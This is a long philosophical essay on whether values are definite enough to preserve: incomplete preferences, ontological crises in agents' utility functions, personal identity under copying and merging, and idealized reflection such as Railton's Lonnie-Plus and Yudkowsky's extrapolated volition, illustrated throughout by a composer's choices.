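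The problem with this bargain is that nobody who changes jobs gets one they prefer to the one they had, since every move is between teaching and the orchestra. The composer has reason to bind herself only if she should judge by her overall chances rather than by comparing what she would get in each case. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for judging by overall chances. On the rival view, she may stick with a gamble if it is guaranteed not to leave her with something she likes less than the alternative would have given her, so she may refuse to bind herself. Wentworth and Lorell also describe their own argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous. For example, it assumes that people look ahead when they bind themselves but not when they later decide whether to swap.

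Thornley denies that an agent needs to fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid losses. Suppose the composer starts with the higher-paid orchestra post. She could swap it for the teaching post and then swap that for the lower-paid orchestra post, since neither swap gives her a job worse than the one she gives up. She would end up with a job she likes less than her first, but her preferences don't force her to make either swap. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the higher-paid orchestra post, she will refuse the lower-paid one, even though she still does not prefer teaching to it. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to act against a preference if her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can plan ahead.

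People rarely know which offers are coming, but Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved similar results for agents that know only the probabilities. Such an agent compares whole plans at the start and avoids any plan that is worse than another available one. If the composer could make and keep such plans, she could accept teaching and draw lots about the orchestra, as planned, and get everything the bargain offered without changing her preferences.

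A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves the change to the beginning, since an agent that has settled on a plan behaves as if it had filled its gaps at once. Petersen answered with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that does not mean it prefers hay, since going to the water would have been just as acceptable. We can add that a mule with a real preference for hay would make the same choice tomorrow, while this one might not. Petersen also considered agents that come across options they had never thought of. Their past choices can then limit their later ones, so that they behave as if some gaps had closed, but Petersen proved that some gaps always stay open.

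The composer can therefore avoid foreseeable losses without filling the gaps in her preferences, as long as she can plan and stick to her plans. Someone who often forgets or abandons plans may have more reason to change their preferences. If the treatment improves the composer's planning, it might make the gaps easier to leave open.

### When the gap is the fact

Choices can sometimes provide evidence of gaps in people's preferences, even though an observer who sees the composer hesitate between two jobs cannot tell whether she has no preference or is struggling to identify one. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that two options can be impossible to compare when their ranges overlap. With an instrumental variable, roughly an outside factor unrelated to people's unobserved tastes, even data on how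 many people chose each option can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They applied their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio, though data of this kind cannot show which voters had gaps in their preferences.

Ranges like these also suggest how someone could keep or lose values that are incomplete. Suppose the composer would always give up four finished bars of music for an evening with her brother, would never give up more than six, and has no preference in between. She has no exact exchange rate for the doctor to find. But if the treatment moved the range to between two and three bars, she would refuse to give up four, which she would always have done before. The doctor could detect that definite change without knowing an exact rate. If only the top of the range moved, from six bars to five and three quarters, it would be much harder to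 say whether anything had changed, since the edges of her range may not be exact either.

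## Values that rest on concepts a better understanding discards

The composer may have no exact way to weigh her music against her brother, but she knows what an evening and a brother are. An agent can lose even that when its understanding of the world improves, because its goals may use concepts that the new understanding no longer contains. This is called an ontological crisis, and the argument for goal preservation assumes that it won't happen.

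Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, illustrated the problem with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas, people and pets, and its utility function gives a number to every arrangement of them. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function only accepts a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when it receives a description of particles. The robot crashes, even though neither the coins nor the utility function has changed.

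Dai thinks human values are just as vulnerable to this problem. People ordinarily divide the world into themselves, other people and inert matter, and treat all three as basic. A mind with this picture can easily be selfish, because it only has to treat one object differently from the rest. A mind that saw only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles were itself. Similarly, people think of pain as if everyone carried a label showing how much they feel, but physics contains no such labels. People who learn physics mostly keep the everyday picture and use the equations for particular calculations, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai doubts this will keep working once people can copy themselves or merge with one another.

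*Ontological crisis*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai considers this a mild crisis at most, because removing the gods from a world of gods, people and matter leaves much the same kind of world. The crisis would be worse for someone who justified nearly everything they did on the grounds that it made their dead ancestors happy.

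Translating people's values into better concepts also can't fill gaps that those values already had. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai gives the example of outcomes that involve unimaginably large numbers of people.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way for an agent to translate its goals from an old model to a new one. The method matches each state x in the new model to a state φ(x) in the old one, and gives x the utility U(φ(x)), where U is the old utility function. If the match is uncertain, x gets the expected utility of the old states it might match.

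The mapping should depend on how the two models work, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are nearly the same, it should pair their states nearly one to one. The method builds this mapping from new states to old along with a second one from old to new. It translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back to compare it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict the agent would see. A computer adjusts both mappings to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

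De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The second column below gives the best mapping that de Blanc's program found, and the third gives the agent's translated goal. For the last column, we imagine a different agent that values the second cell in its old model at 1, the third at −1 and both ends at 0.

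| New cell | Matching old cell | Value to de Blanc's agent | Value to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The other agent slightly prefers the middle cell to either end. But both corridors are symmetrical, so flipping the mapping from left to right leaves the mismatch unchanged. In the flipped mapping, the middle cell is more likely to match the third old cell, so it is worth −0.007 and the agent prefers the ends. Two equally good mappings therefore give opposite answers. A more exact search might settle on an even split, making the middle cell worth exactly 0, but that would only average the two answers.

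De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. It can also give a strange result even when the mapping is certain. Suppose a robot wants to be as far right as possible among ten positions, worth 0 to 9, and then discovers that each consists of ten smaller ones. Every small position lies inside exactly one old position, so the last ten are all worth 9, and the robot has no reason to go further than the first of them. If utility rose by a tenth at every small step, the robot would go all the way to the end and would still rank the old positions as before. Its original utility function does not determine which extension to use. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) treats such changes of scale as one class among many translation problems.

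When relativity replaced Newton's theory, physicists had two candidates for the single quantity they had called mass: proper mass, which does not depend on speed, and relativistic mass, which does. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Hartry Field argued that Newtonians' word "mass" referred partly to each, and that no fact makes it refer to only one. At the speed of a car, the two differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% larger. If a rock were accelerated to that speed, someone who had wanted its mass to stay the same would have got their wish if "mass" meant proper mass, but not if it meant relativistic mass.

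### Copying, merging and editing

Self-modification could produce such cases by changing the facts that people's concepts rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes the special concern people have for one particular future person, the one they will be. Suppose the composer has this concern and wants her own future to be long. She decides to upload, and the scan will destroy her brain. The company that runs the computer can pay for either one copy that lives for 60 years or two that live for 40 years each.

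Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two new bodies. *Parfit on Identity and Continuity*, a set of lecture notes, lists three possible answers to what happened to the original person. They might have died, which seems wrong because they would have survived if only one half had been transplanted. They might be one of the two survivors, but any choice between them is arbitrary. Or they might be both, but then two different people would be the same person as one earlier person. In *Personal identity* (Parfit, 1971), Derek Parfit denied that the question "would it still be me?" must have a definite answer, or that the answer must matter much. He thought the relation that matters is one he called R, which *What Matters in Survival* defines as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause.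 Unlike identity, R can branch. Parfit (1993) noted that the original person is continuous with both successors, though the successors are not continuous with each other.

The composer's wish for a long future of her own could therefore become any of these:

| What "my own future" comes to mean | One copy, 60 years | Two copies, 40 years each |
|---|---|---|
| The life of whoever is identical to me, which is nobody if there are two | 60 | 0 |
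| One future, in which two copies have half a share each | 60 | 40 |
| Every life that continues mine, counted in full | 60 | 80 |

The first two readings favour one copy and the third favours two. Nothing the composer has done or wanted so far supports one reading over the others, because she has had exactly one successor every morning of her life, and all three readings agree in that case.

The first reading has the odd consequence that ordering a second attempt to copy her can lower her chance of survival. Suppose that each attempt independently works 60% of the time. With one attempt, she has a 60% chance of survival. With two, the chance that exactly one works is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Yet the chance that at least one works is 84%, and most people would surely order both.

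Even if she rejects the first reading, the other two can conflict. Both favour making two copies if each would live for more than 60 years, and making only one if each of the two would live for less than 30. Between 30 and 60 years, the two readings favour different choices, and her wish for a long future doesn't settle how many copies to make.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep the common-sense idea of identity by saying that two people were there all along and shared their life until the division. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis, 1983), he discusses Parfit's objection that this misrepresents the ordinary desire to survive, using a case in which one of the two dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. If Lewis is right about identity, the composer's wish before the scan belongs to two people. It could be a wish that at least one of them live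 long or that both do, and his view does not settle which she wants.

Once two copies exist, each has a single future again and the wish is definite for each, but they now compete. Suppose the composer had put aside $100,000 for her own old age. Both copies remember saving it and say they care about their own future, and each wants the money. If the doctor compared their values word for word, he would find that both had kept hers. Two copies of a chess robot could compete in the same way if its function counted the games won by "this machine", though its engineer could rewrite the function to count both machines' wins or only one's. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists as an open question which of two copies of a software agent is the original.

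Copying also unsettles values that are not about oneself. Someone who believes in one vote per person may never have had to ask what a person is. Suppose one of 1,000 voters makes 999 copies of herself. If each copy gets a vote, she and her copies have 1,000 of the 1,999 votes, a majority. If they all share one vote, they must still share it after living apart for fifty years and coming to disagree about everything.

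Merging causes the opposite problem. Suppose one copy cheats the other out of the savings, and ten years later they merge into a single mind that remembers both lives. The composer thinks people should repay those they have wronged, but the merged mind is both the wrongdoer and the victim, so it could repay only itself. Perhaps the debt has disappeared. Or perhaps repayment was only a way to show respect for someone else, in which case the merged mind might owe it to the rest of the world to behave better.

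Editing memories weakens the links between a person and their later selves even without division. Suppose the composer uploads as a single copy and then deletes a tenth of her remaining pre-scan memories every year. After ten years she has 35% of those memories, and after twenty she has 12%, although her mind each year is very like her mind the year before. She could care about her later self in proportion to what that self remembers, or care fully as long as each year's mind closely resembles the last. Parfit thought that personal identity is by nature a matter of degree, which makes the first option reasonable without ruling out the second. Ordinary forgetting raises the same question, but few people ask it because the change is so slow.

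### Whether the old concepts still apply

One reply is that the old concepts describe real patterns, which still exist after a better theory explains them. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends that they go on valuing warmth rather than despair that there is "really" no heat, because warm water is as warm as ever and they have only learned what its warmth consists of. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter, for example, should still prefer it.

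Arbital acknowledges that a mind that stopped caring about warmth would also be consistent, so the advice has to appeal to people who have not yet made up their minds. It also says the advice is harder to follow when one concept turns out to cover two things, as it would if people had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one kind of warmth. The composer's concept of "my own future" has this problem, because it covered both a life that continues hers and the only life that does.

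In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when an old concept is guaranteed to carry over to a new model. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a container. Anyone can measure it from either of two separate portions of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give almost no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a concept with both properties can be recovered from any other model that makes the same predictions about the two portions and fully explains how they are related. They also proved that, without further assumptions, only such concepts have this guarantee. Both results hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

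Such concepts do not always exist. In ordinary life, the composer's face, her handwriting and her memories are each enough to identify her, which is roughly the first property. After the copying, a childhood memory still shows that a mind continues the composer's, but not which of the two copies that mind is. So the idea of someone who continues her may carry over, but the idea of the one person who is her no longer has the agreement between different signs that made it reliable. A translation may still exist, but it is no longer guaranteed, and the real-patterns reply gives her a definite answer only where the two ideas still coincide.

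Other critics of Dai's argument point out that people revise their picture of the world all the time and behave much as before. One said that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Another was depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning, then decided that caring about things was just how their brain worked, and ended up enjoying life more. A commenter in *When is a fetus or baby capable of feeling pain* accepted that abortion is a present difficulty but thought that real people do not now have big problems of this sort without clear solutions, though they granted that a superintelligence with a million copies would.

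This steadiness is good evidence that the possible translations agree about apples. It is weaker evidence about copying, because people can keep their everyday concepts until they meet a case those concepts don't fit. A commenter on Dai's work suggested that an agent look for a simple rule in its new concepts that reproduces most of its old choices. But every reading in the composer's table reproduces all of her old choices, since nobody had ever copied her.

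Dai raised the possibility that no translation is principled enough to accept, in which case people would have good reason to be nihilists. One reply is that the problem has too many solutions, not too few. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) gives an example with at least six. A programmer who thinks in Newton's terms builds an AI that cares only about people who exist now. In relativity, which distant events are happening "now" depends on the observer's speed and direction. For someone on the equator, the Earth's rotation alone shifts the present moment in the Andromeda galaxy by about three years either way each day. The AI could use its own motion, so that people there would start and stop mattering as its motion changed. It could pick a standard frame of reference, count only people born early enough for light from their birth to have reached it, or count everyone except those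 whose birthplace its own signals could have reached before they were born. It could also ignore dates of birth altogether, or guess what the programmer would have wanted. The post describes all of these as somewhat counterintuitive but does not claim that any is wrong.

Having several solutions need not make people's values diverge. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a hypothetical egoist who accepts Parfit's view of identity and begins to care about people who are partly the same person as the egoist, which brings the egoist's values closer to a utilitarian's. But it also describes a case in which two people who refuse to coerce others come to see their own minds as made up of parts with different aims. One still thinks it fine to force oneself to work, while the other now regards that as coercion too. They started with almost the same value and made the same discovery, and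 neither seems to have made a mistake.

A translation can be useful without settling every case. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a commenter argued that a translated concept of a diamond could leave open whether a diamond is still there after being taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled. The composer could similarly act on whatever all the acceptable readings of her wish agree about and treat the rest as open. If she accepts Parfit's reasons for rejecting the first reading, she can definitely say that two copies with 70 years each are better than one with 60, and that two with 20 years each are worse. To choose in the case of two copies with 40 years each, she would have to add something to her values. She could accept that, but her old values would not have made the choice for her. The timing also matters, because both copies will remember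 choosing a rule for dividing her savings if she adopts it before the scan. If she leaves the matter open, each copy will have a $100,000 incentive to prefer the reading that favours it.

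## Whether ideal reflection would settle what a person values

The composer could not choose between one copy and two without adding something to her values. But she may already have an answer that she has not thought hard enough to find. If she had all the relevant facts and unlimited time, she might settle on one reading of her wish for a long future, and we could say that she had valued this all along. Philosophers call this imagined improvement of a person an idealization. It offers the strongest case that human values are definite, because an improved version of each person might reach definite answers even if people's present motives are as conflicted and changeable as the experiments suggest.

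### What a better-informed self would want

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Railton gives him an adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, character and circumstances, a perfect imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not.

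The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's position, which can differ from what he wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, so he doesn't need more, but he may well want Lonnie to look for some. Railton also held that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the fluids good, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wishes. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus has those wishes.

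Railton asked what is good for a person, but the composer may care about finishing a symphony that does her no good. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, similarly defined values themselves as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. That leaves open who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says Lewis required a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

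The most detailed account of ideal reflection is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that a powerful artificial intelligence should act on what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has not helped him. In a harder example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

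Yudkowsky expected that reflection would not always give a clear answer. He used "spread" for cases where a person's improved self could end up wanting any of several things, and "muddle" for cases of self-contradiction, such as someone who wants a banana only while they don't have one. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the improved self's wishes to the present self.

Idealization explains how people can be wrong about what they value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three examples. A man wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot with no feelings. A woman campaigns for a cause, but would stop if she realized she was only doing it to impress a friend. Another man would rather buy a grand piano than give $10,000 to prevent deaths from malaria, but would give the money if he pictured those deaths vividly. If people valued whatever they felt drawn to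 at the moment, none of the three could be mistaken about their values.

But these mistakes differ. The puppy's owner wants to make a conscious animal happy and is wrong about how to do it, so correcting his belief doesn't change his goal. The man who wants the piano already knows that his money would save lives, so somebody has to decide whether his feelings when he pictures the deaths should count for more than his feelings when he sits down at the piano.

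### Whether one mind could know it all

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining well-being by what a person would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. In one of his examples, a person's fully informed self must know what each of their possible first kisses would be like to say which would be best. But after several kisses, nobody can experience another one as a first kiss. The philosopher Connie Rosati and others also doubted that a single mind could have an accurate impression of every life open to a person.

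The composer would face this problem in choosing between a career in a distant city and a life near her brother. If she stays near him, part of the experience is never having known anything else. Suppose her ideal self lives both lives in turn and forgets the first before starting the second. Each life then feels as it would if it were her only one, but whoever compares them afterwards must remember both. Having lived twice, that person may find either life dull in a way the composer never would.

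Railton saw that giving someone so much information might disturb the wishes we are trying to discover, and he pointed out that ordinary surveys have the same problem. He thought we would need a theory of these disturbances so that we could correct for them, as the economists hoped to correct for loss aversion. But such a correction makes sense only if there was an undisturbed wish to recover, and whether the composer had one about close trade-offs is the point in dispute.

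This objection is weaker against modest idealizations. For example, Lonnie-Plus needs to know about dehydration, but not about every possible first kiss. Railton suggested building up from such cases, since we can often say how one new fact would change someone's desires, and a large change in belief can consist of many small ones. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called a big "if". Despite his doubts, Sobel regards informed desires as the most plausible basis for an account of well-being.

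### Why improve anyone's desires at all

Even if a perfectly informed self is possible, its wishes might not matter. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealization to having a watch serviced. A service can make the watch more accurate only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Someone who thinks that things are valuable independently of our attitudes has a similar reason to consult well-informed people. But someone who thinks that the composer's own attitudes make things valuable for her seems to have no such reason, and perhaps should go by the attitudes she already has.

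Sobel sets out several replies that Enoch considered. One is that informed wishes fit our judgments about what is good for people better than uninformed ones do. Enoch answers that this fit is not enough to support a theory, because we could devise many theories that fit equally well. Another is that people who are unsure about an option try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He grants that his argument does not defeat someone who offers idealization as a replacement for our ordinary idea of value rather than an explanation of it.

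Sobel himself replies that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable, wants a marriage that she cannot have. Sobel also describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can understand why these precautions help without knowing the person's favourite in advance, because they let the person respond to each flavour as it is.

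This is a good reason to tell the composer what her options are like, but not obviously a reason to make her calmer, kinder or more consistent, as many idealizations would. The philosopher Donald Hubin proposed a more cautious view, on which information only helps people find the means to what they already want for its own sake. If they get something and are disappointed, that is a sign they never wanted it for its own sake. Hubin's view doesn't rely on imaginary selves, but it gives the composer a definite answer only if her basic wants are already definite. Enoch was not satisfied with Sobel's defence either, and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

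### Choosing a procedure with nothing to hold fixed

An engineer who can read the chess robot's utility function can learn what the robot values without imagining a wiser version of it. Carlsmith points out that for humans, idealization is supposed to turn a jumble of motives into something like a utility function, so we can't choose a procedure by checking that it leaves that function unchanged. Yet some procedures plainly don't count as idealization, such as a precise rewiring that could turn the composer into someone whose only wish is to eat bricks.

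Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which no human brain could hold. This version has a brain the size of a galaxy, so Carlsmith calls him galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He cannot explain why it is good, except that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, and his short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith can create either this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have understood something precious that Carlsmith cannot, or he may now be an alien who merely started out as Carlsmith.

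A more ordinary case is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She now thinks reading it would be brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. One possible test disqualifies any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as a speaker who could persuade her of anything. But children grow attached to whichever family brings them up, so the test would also discredit their love for their parents, which few people would accept. And the novel might pass the test, if a novel with a different vision of life would not have changed her.

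A composer who knew all the facts would still have to decide how much her brother and her music matter, so she would be no better placed than SuperReasoner in the cafeteria. Yet full information seems the best candidate for a procedure that the facts alone could justify, since a fully informed person has nothing left to learn before deciding. Many people are drawn to idealization because they agree with the philosopher David Hume that facts cannot tell anyone what to want for its own sake. If they accept that, they have no reason to expect even a complete set of facts to tell them.

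More specific procedures require choices that the facts do not determine. In reflective equilibrium, for example, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Someone has to decide how many judgments to give up for a simpler principle. Scientists may favour simple theories because such theories are often true, but that reason does not apply to values if there is no independent truth about them.

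It is also unclear why a being with full information should have authority over the creature it came from. Carlsmith asks what an ant or a rock would value if it knew everything. We could imagine an ant growing into a godlike mind, but it seems strange to ask that mind what the ant really wants. Yudkowsky jokes about a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. The post *coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects that Yudkowsky's proposal lacks a theory of what kinds of thing can become wise. Without such a theory, it is hard to say why a human should defer to galaxy Joe if an ant need not defer to a galaxy-sized ant.

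The composer could instead use her present attitudes to choose a procedure. Yudkowsky's proposal partly works this way, because it extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated. If she trusts calm reflection more than excitement, her ideal self will be calm. But her attitudes to ways of thinking may conflict as much as her other attitudes do. On Monday she may believe that she judges best when calm, and on Friday, absorbed in her score, that calm people miss the point of music. Carlsmith suggests that some people's choice of procedure might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast.

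People can also clearly prefer procedures that seem mistaken, such as fixing their beliefs early and never looking at contrary evidence again. It is also not obvious that what someone wants to want should overrule what they want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but perhaps only because it is kinder than the desire. Suppose a man loves his brother but wishes he were ruthless enough to abandon him. This case has the same structure, yet few people would say that he really valued ruthlessness.

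If the composer's present attitudes might lead her to a bad procedure, it doesn't help to ask which one she would choose if she were wiser, because she would already need a procedure for imagining her wiser self. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to use the best one. She also can't rely on the approval of the self that a procedure produces, just as she can't rely on the gladness of former patients, since the egoist who read the novel and the altruist who didn't will both be glad of their choice.

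More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ten copies of the composer think for a thousand years, and another ten review every step. Someone could always ask for a hundred copies, or for another group to review the reviewers. In ordinary life, people stop checking when it is no longer worth the time and effort. An imaginary procedure takes no real time or effort, so there is no natural place to stop.

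### The same facts in a different order

Railton's big "if" concerned path dependence. Suppose the composer gives music 52% of the weight in her decisions and her brother 48%. A biography of a solitary genius moves its readers ten points towards their work, and a family memoir moves its readers ten points towards their relatives. Neither book affects someone who already gives the other side 55% or more. If the composer reads the biography first, she moves to 62% for music, and the memoir then has no effect. If she reads the memoir first, she moves to 58% for her brother, and the biography then has no effect. Either way, she has read the same two books and knows the same facts.

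The order of larger steps may also matter. The blog post *CEV* argues that people differ more in their distant ideals than in their thinking about immediate matters, so the further we extrapolate their wishes, the harder they are to reconcile. One suggestion in the discussion is to reconcile people's wishes before extrapolating them. The composer could likewise reconcile her own conflicting wishes before or after improving her knowledge, and nothing guarantees that she would end up with the same values either way.

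One response is to hope that, after enough books, friends and years, every version of the composer would come to value the same things. Railton offered some support for this by observing that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. If full information fixed all her beliefs, it might fix most of her desires too. But people who share a way of life often get both their beliefs and their desires from it, so the correlation does not show that the beliefs produce the desires.

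Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis's paper, described a view on which all rational creatures would converge about right and wrong. On this view, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after reasoning from valid principles. One such principle might be that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to that extent desirable. Smith acknowledged that if no such principles are valid, every claim that an act is right is strictly false, unless we settle for a less ambitious idea of rightness.

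Some people might bet on convergence without much evidence. If all paths lead to the same values, the composer gains by following one, and if they don't, all the end points are equally good and she has nothing to lose. A reader of Carlsmith's work replied that this reasoning suits only people whose values are still unsettled. If the composer is already sure that she would never abandon her brother, she would lose something she now cares about by following a path that changed her mind. She could safely use a bold procedure for her puzzle about copies, where she has no firm view, and a more conservative one for anything that affects her brother.

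### Where the ideal selves agree

Another response is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Some people are bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. To make this precise, we can call an ideal self acceptable if there is no good reason to dismiss it as a distortion of the person. A claim about what the person values is then definitely true if all acceptable ideal selves agree with it, definitely false if all of them reject it, and otherwise unsettled.

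Suppose the composer has three acceptable ideal selves. One read the biography first and gives music 62% of the weight, and another read the memoir first and gives it 42%. The third discussed each book with a sceptical friend, so neither moved her, and she still gives it 52%. They consider four ways for the composer to live. A life spent mostly on music scores 10 for music and 2 for her brother, and a life spent mostly with him scores 2 and 10. A balanced life scores 6.5 for each. The fourth option is a machine that would keep her in constant bliss, with no music and no brother, which scores 0 for both. For the self who read the biography first, the musical life is worth 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × 2, or about 7.0. The value of each life to each self is calculated in the same way.

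| Way of life | Biography first | Memoir first | Moved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly music | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Balanced | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mostly her brother | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Bliss machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the six possible pairs of these lives, three are settled, because the composer definitely values each of the other lives above the bliss machine. The other three pairs are unsettled. For example, two of her ideal selves prefer a life of mostly music to a life spent mostly with her brother, but one disagrees, which is enough to leave that pair unsettled. The balanced life is definitely among her top two. Her best option is definitely one of the three lives outside the machine, although none of those three is definitely the best.

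The result depends heavily on which selves we accept. Suppose another version of the composer has spent a month in the bliss machine and now ranks it above everything else. If we accept her, none of the six comparisons is settled. If we think the machine acts on people like an addictive drug, we can exclude her and keep the three answers we had. In general, adding a self can unsettle claims but never settle them, and removing one has the opposite effect.

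The problem of choosing a procedure therefore remains, but it is milder. The composer only has to exclude versions of herself that have lost touch with what she cares about, rather than find the one true version. Some of the versions to exclude are easy to recognize. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they might disagree about galaxy Joe's machines. In harder cases, such as the reader of the egoist novel, it may be unclear whether to exclude someone, and therefore whether the claims that only this person disputes are settled.

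The test treats agreement for a claim and agreement against it alike, but Yudkowsky wanted his artificial intelligence to be more cautious about acting than about holding back. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, he thought this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake. He also wanted the machine to stop safely and visibly, instead of guessing, if people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to read.

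### If there are facts about what matters

Some moral realists, including Enoch, hold that things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On their view, idealization makes a person better at judging what is good, as servicing a watch makes it better at keeping time. The composer's three ideal selves rank the four lives differently, so at most one of them can be right. A realist might welcome a treatment that changed her values if it helped her to see what matters, and might regret one that preserved her errors.

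Realists can also criticize people whose values would not change under ideal reflection. *Subjectivism and moral authority* discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants only to make others suffer and would still want this after perfect reflection. He makes no mistake by the standard of his ideal self, but a realist can say that he is wrong about what is worth wanting.

However, facts of this kind would settle what the composer ought to care about, and she might care about something else. The facts could also have gaps. Railton called himself a realist, though he built facts about value out of ordinary facts about people and their circumstances. He thought nobody could know in advance how many moral questions have determinate answers.

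Realists must also explain how people could find the facts. Some identify goodness with a natural property that our word "good" refers to. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) recounts the philosopher Sharon Street's objection that another community could use its own word for a different property, and that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes determines whose use is better. If she is right, this kind of realism does not decide between the composer's ideal selves, since each is correct in her own use of the word.

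Wei Dai has raised the possibility that defining values by ideal reflection is only a stopgap. People who knew much less about mathematics might have defined a mathematical truth as whatever an ideal mathematician would believe. That definition might have served them well, but there are now more direct accounts. Ideal reflection could likewise be a useful guide to values until somebody works out what they are. The composer would then have a reason to consult her ideal selves, but their disagreement would not prove that her question had no answer.

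### Values that people make by choosing

Carlsmith draws a different lesson, using the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between passive and active ethics. People are passive when they try to discover and obey an existing standard, and active when they help to create one. Suppose the composer believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, following this rule means doing whatever she would do in her current situation, which doesn't help her decide. She eventually has to choose, and on this view her choice makes something valuable to her that was not definitely so before.

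Carlsmith would therefore treat ideal selves as advisers he can ignore. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks this would be just another fact about the friend, who could still refuse to follow that self even if every procedure for ideal reflection led to it. That convergence would settle what the friend values only if he chose to accept it.

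One objection is that a choice made without a standard is arbitrary, like picking one of two identical tins of soup. Carlsmith has no complete answer, but he notes that people care about these choices, whereas they are indifferent between the tins. The composer would also be choosing with the motives she already has. This makes the idea most plausible where her ideal selves disagree, because some developed version of her then supports each option. If she rejected something that all of them accepted, it is less clear what she would be basing her choice on, though she might have noticed a flaw in the procedures that produced those selves.

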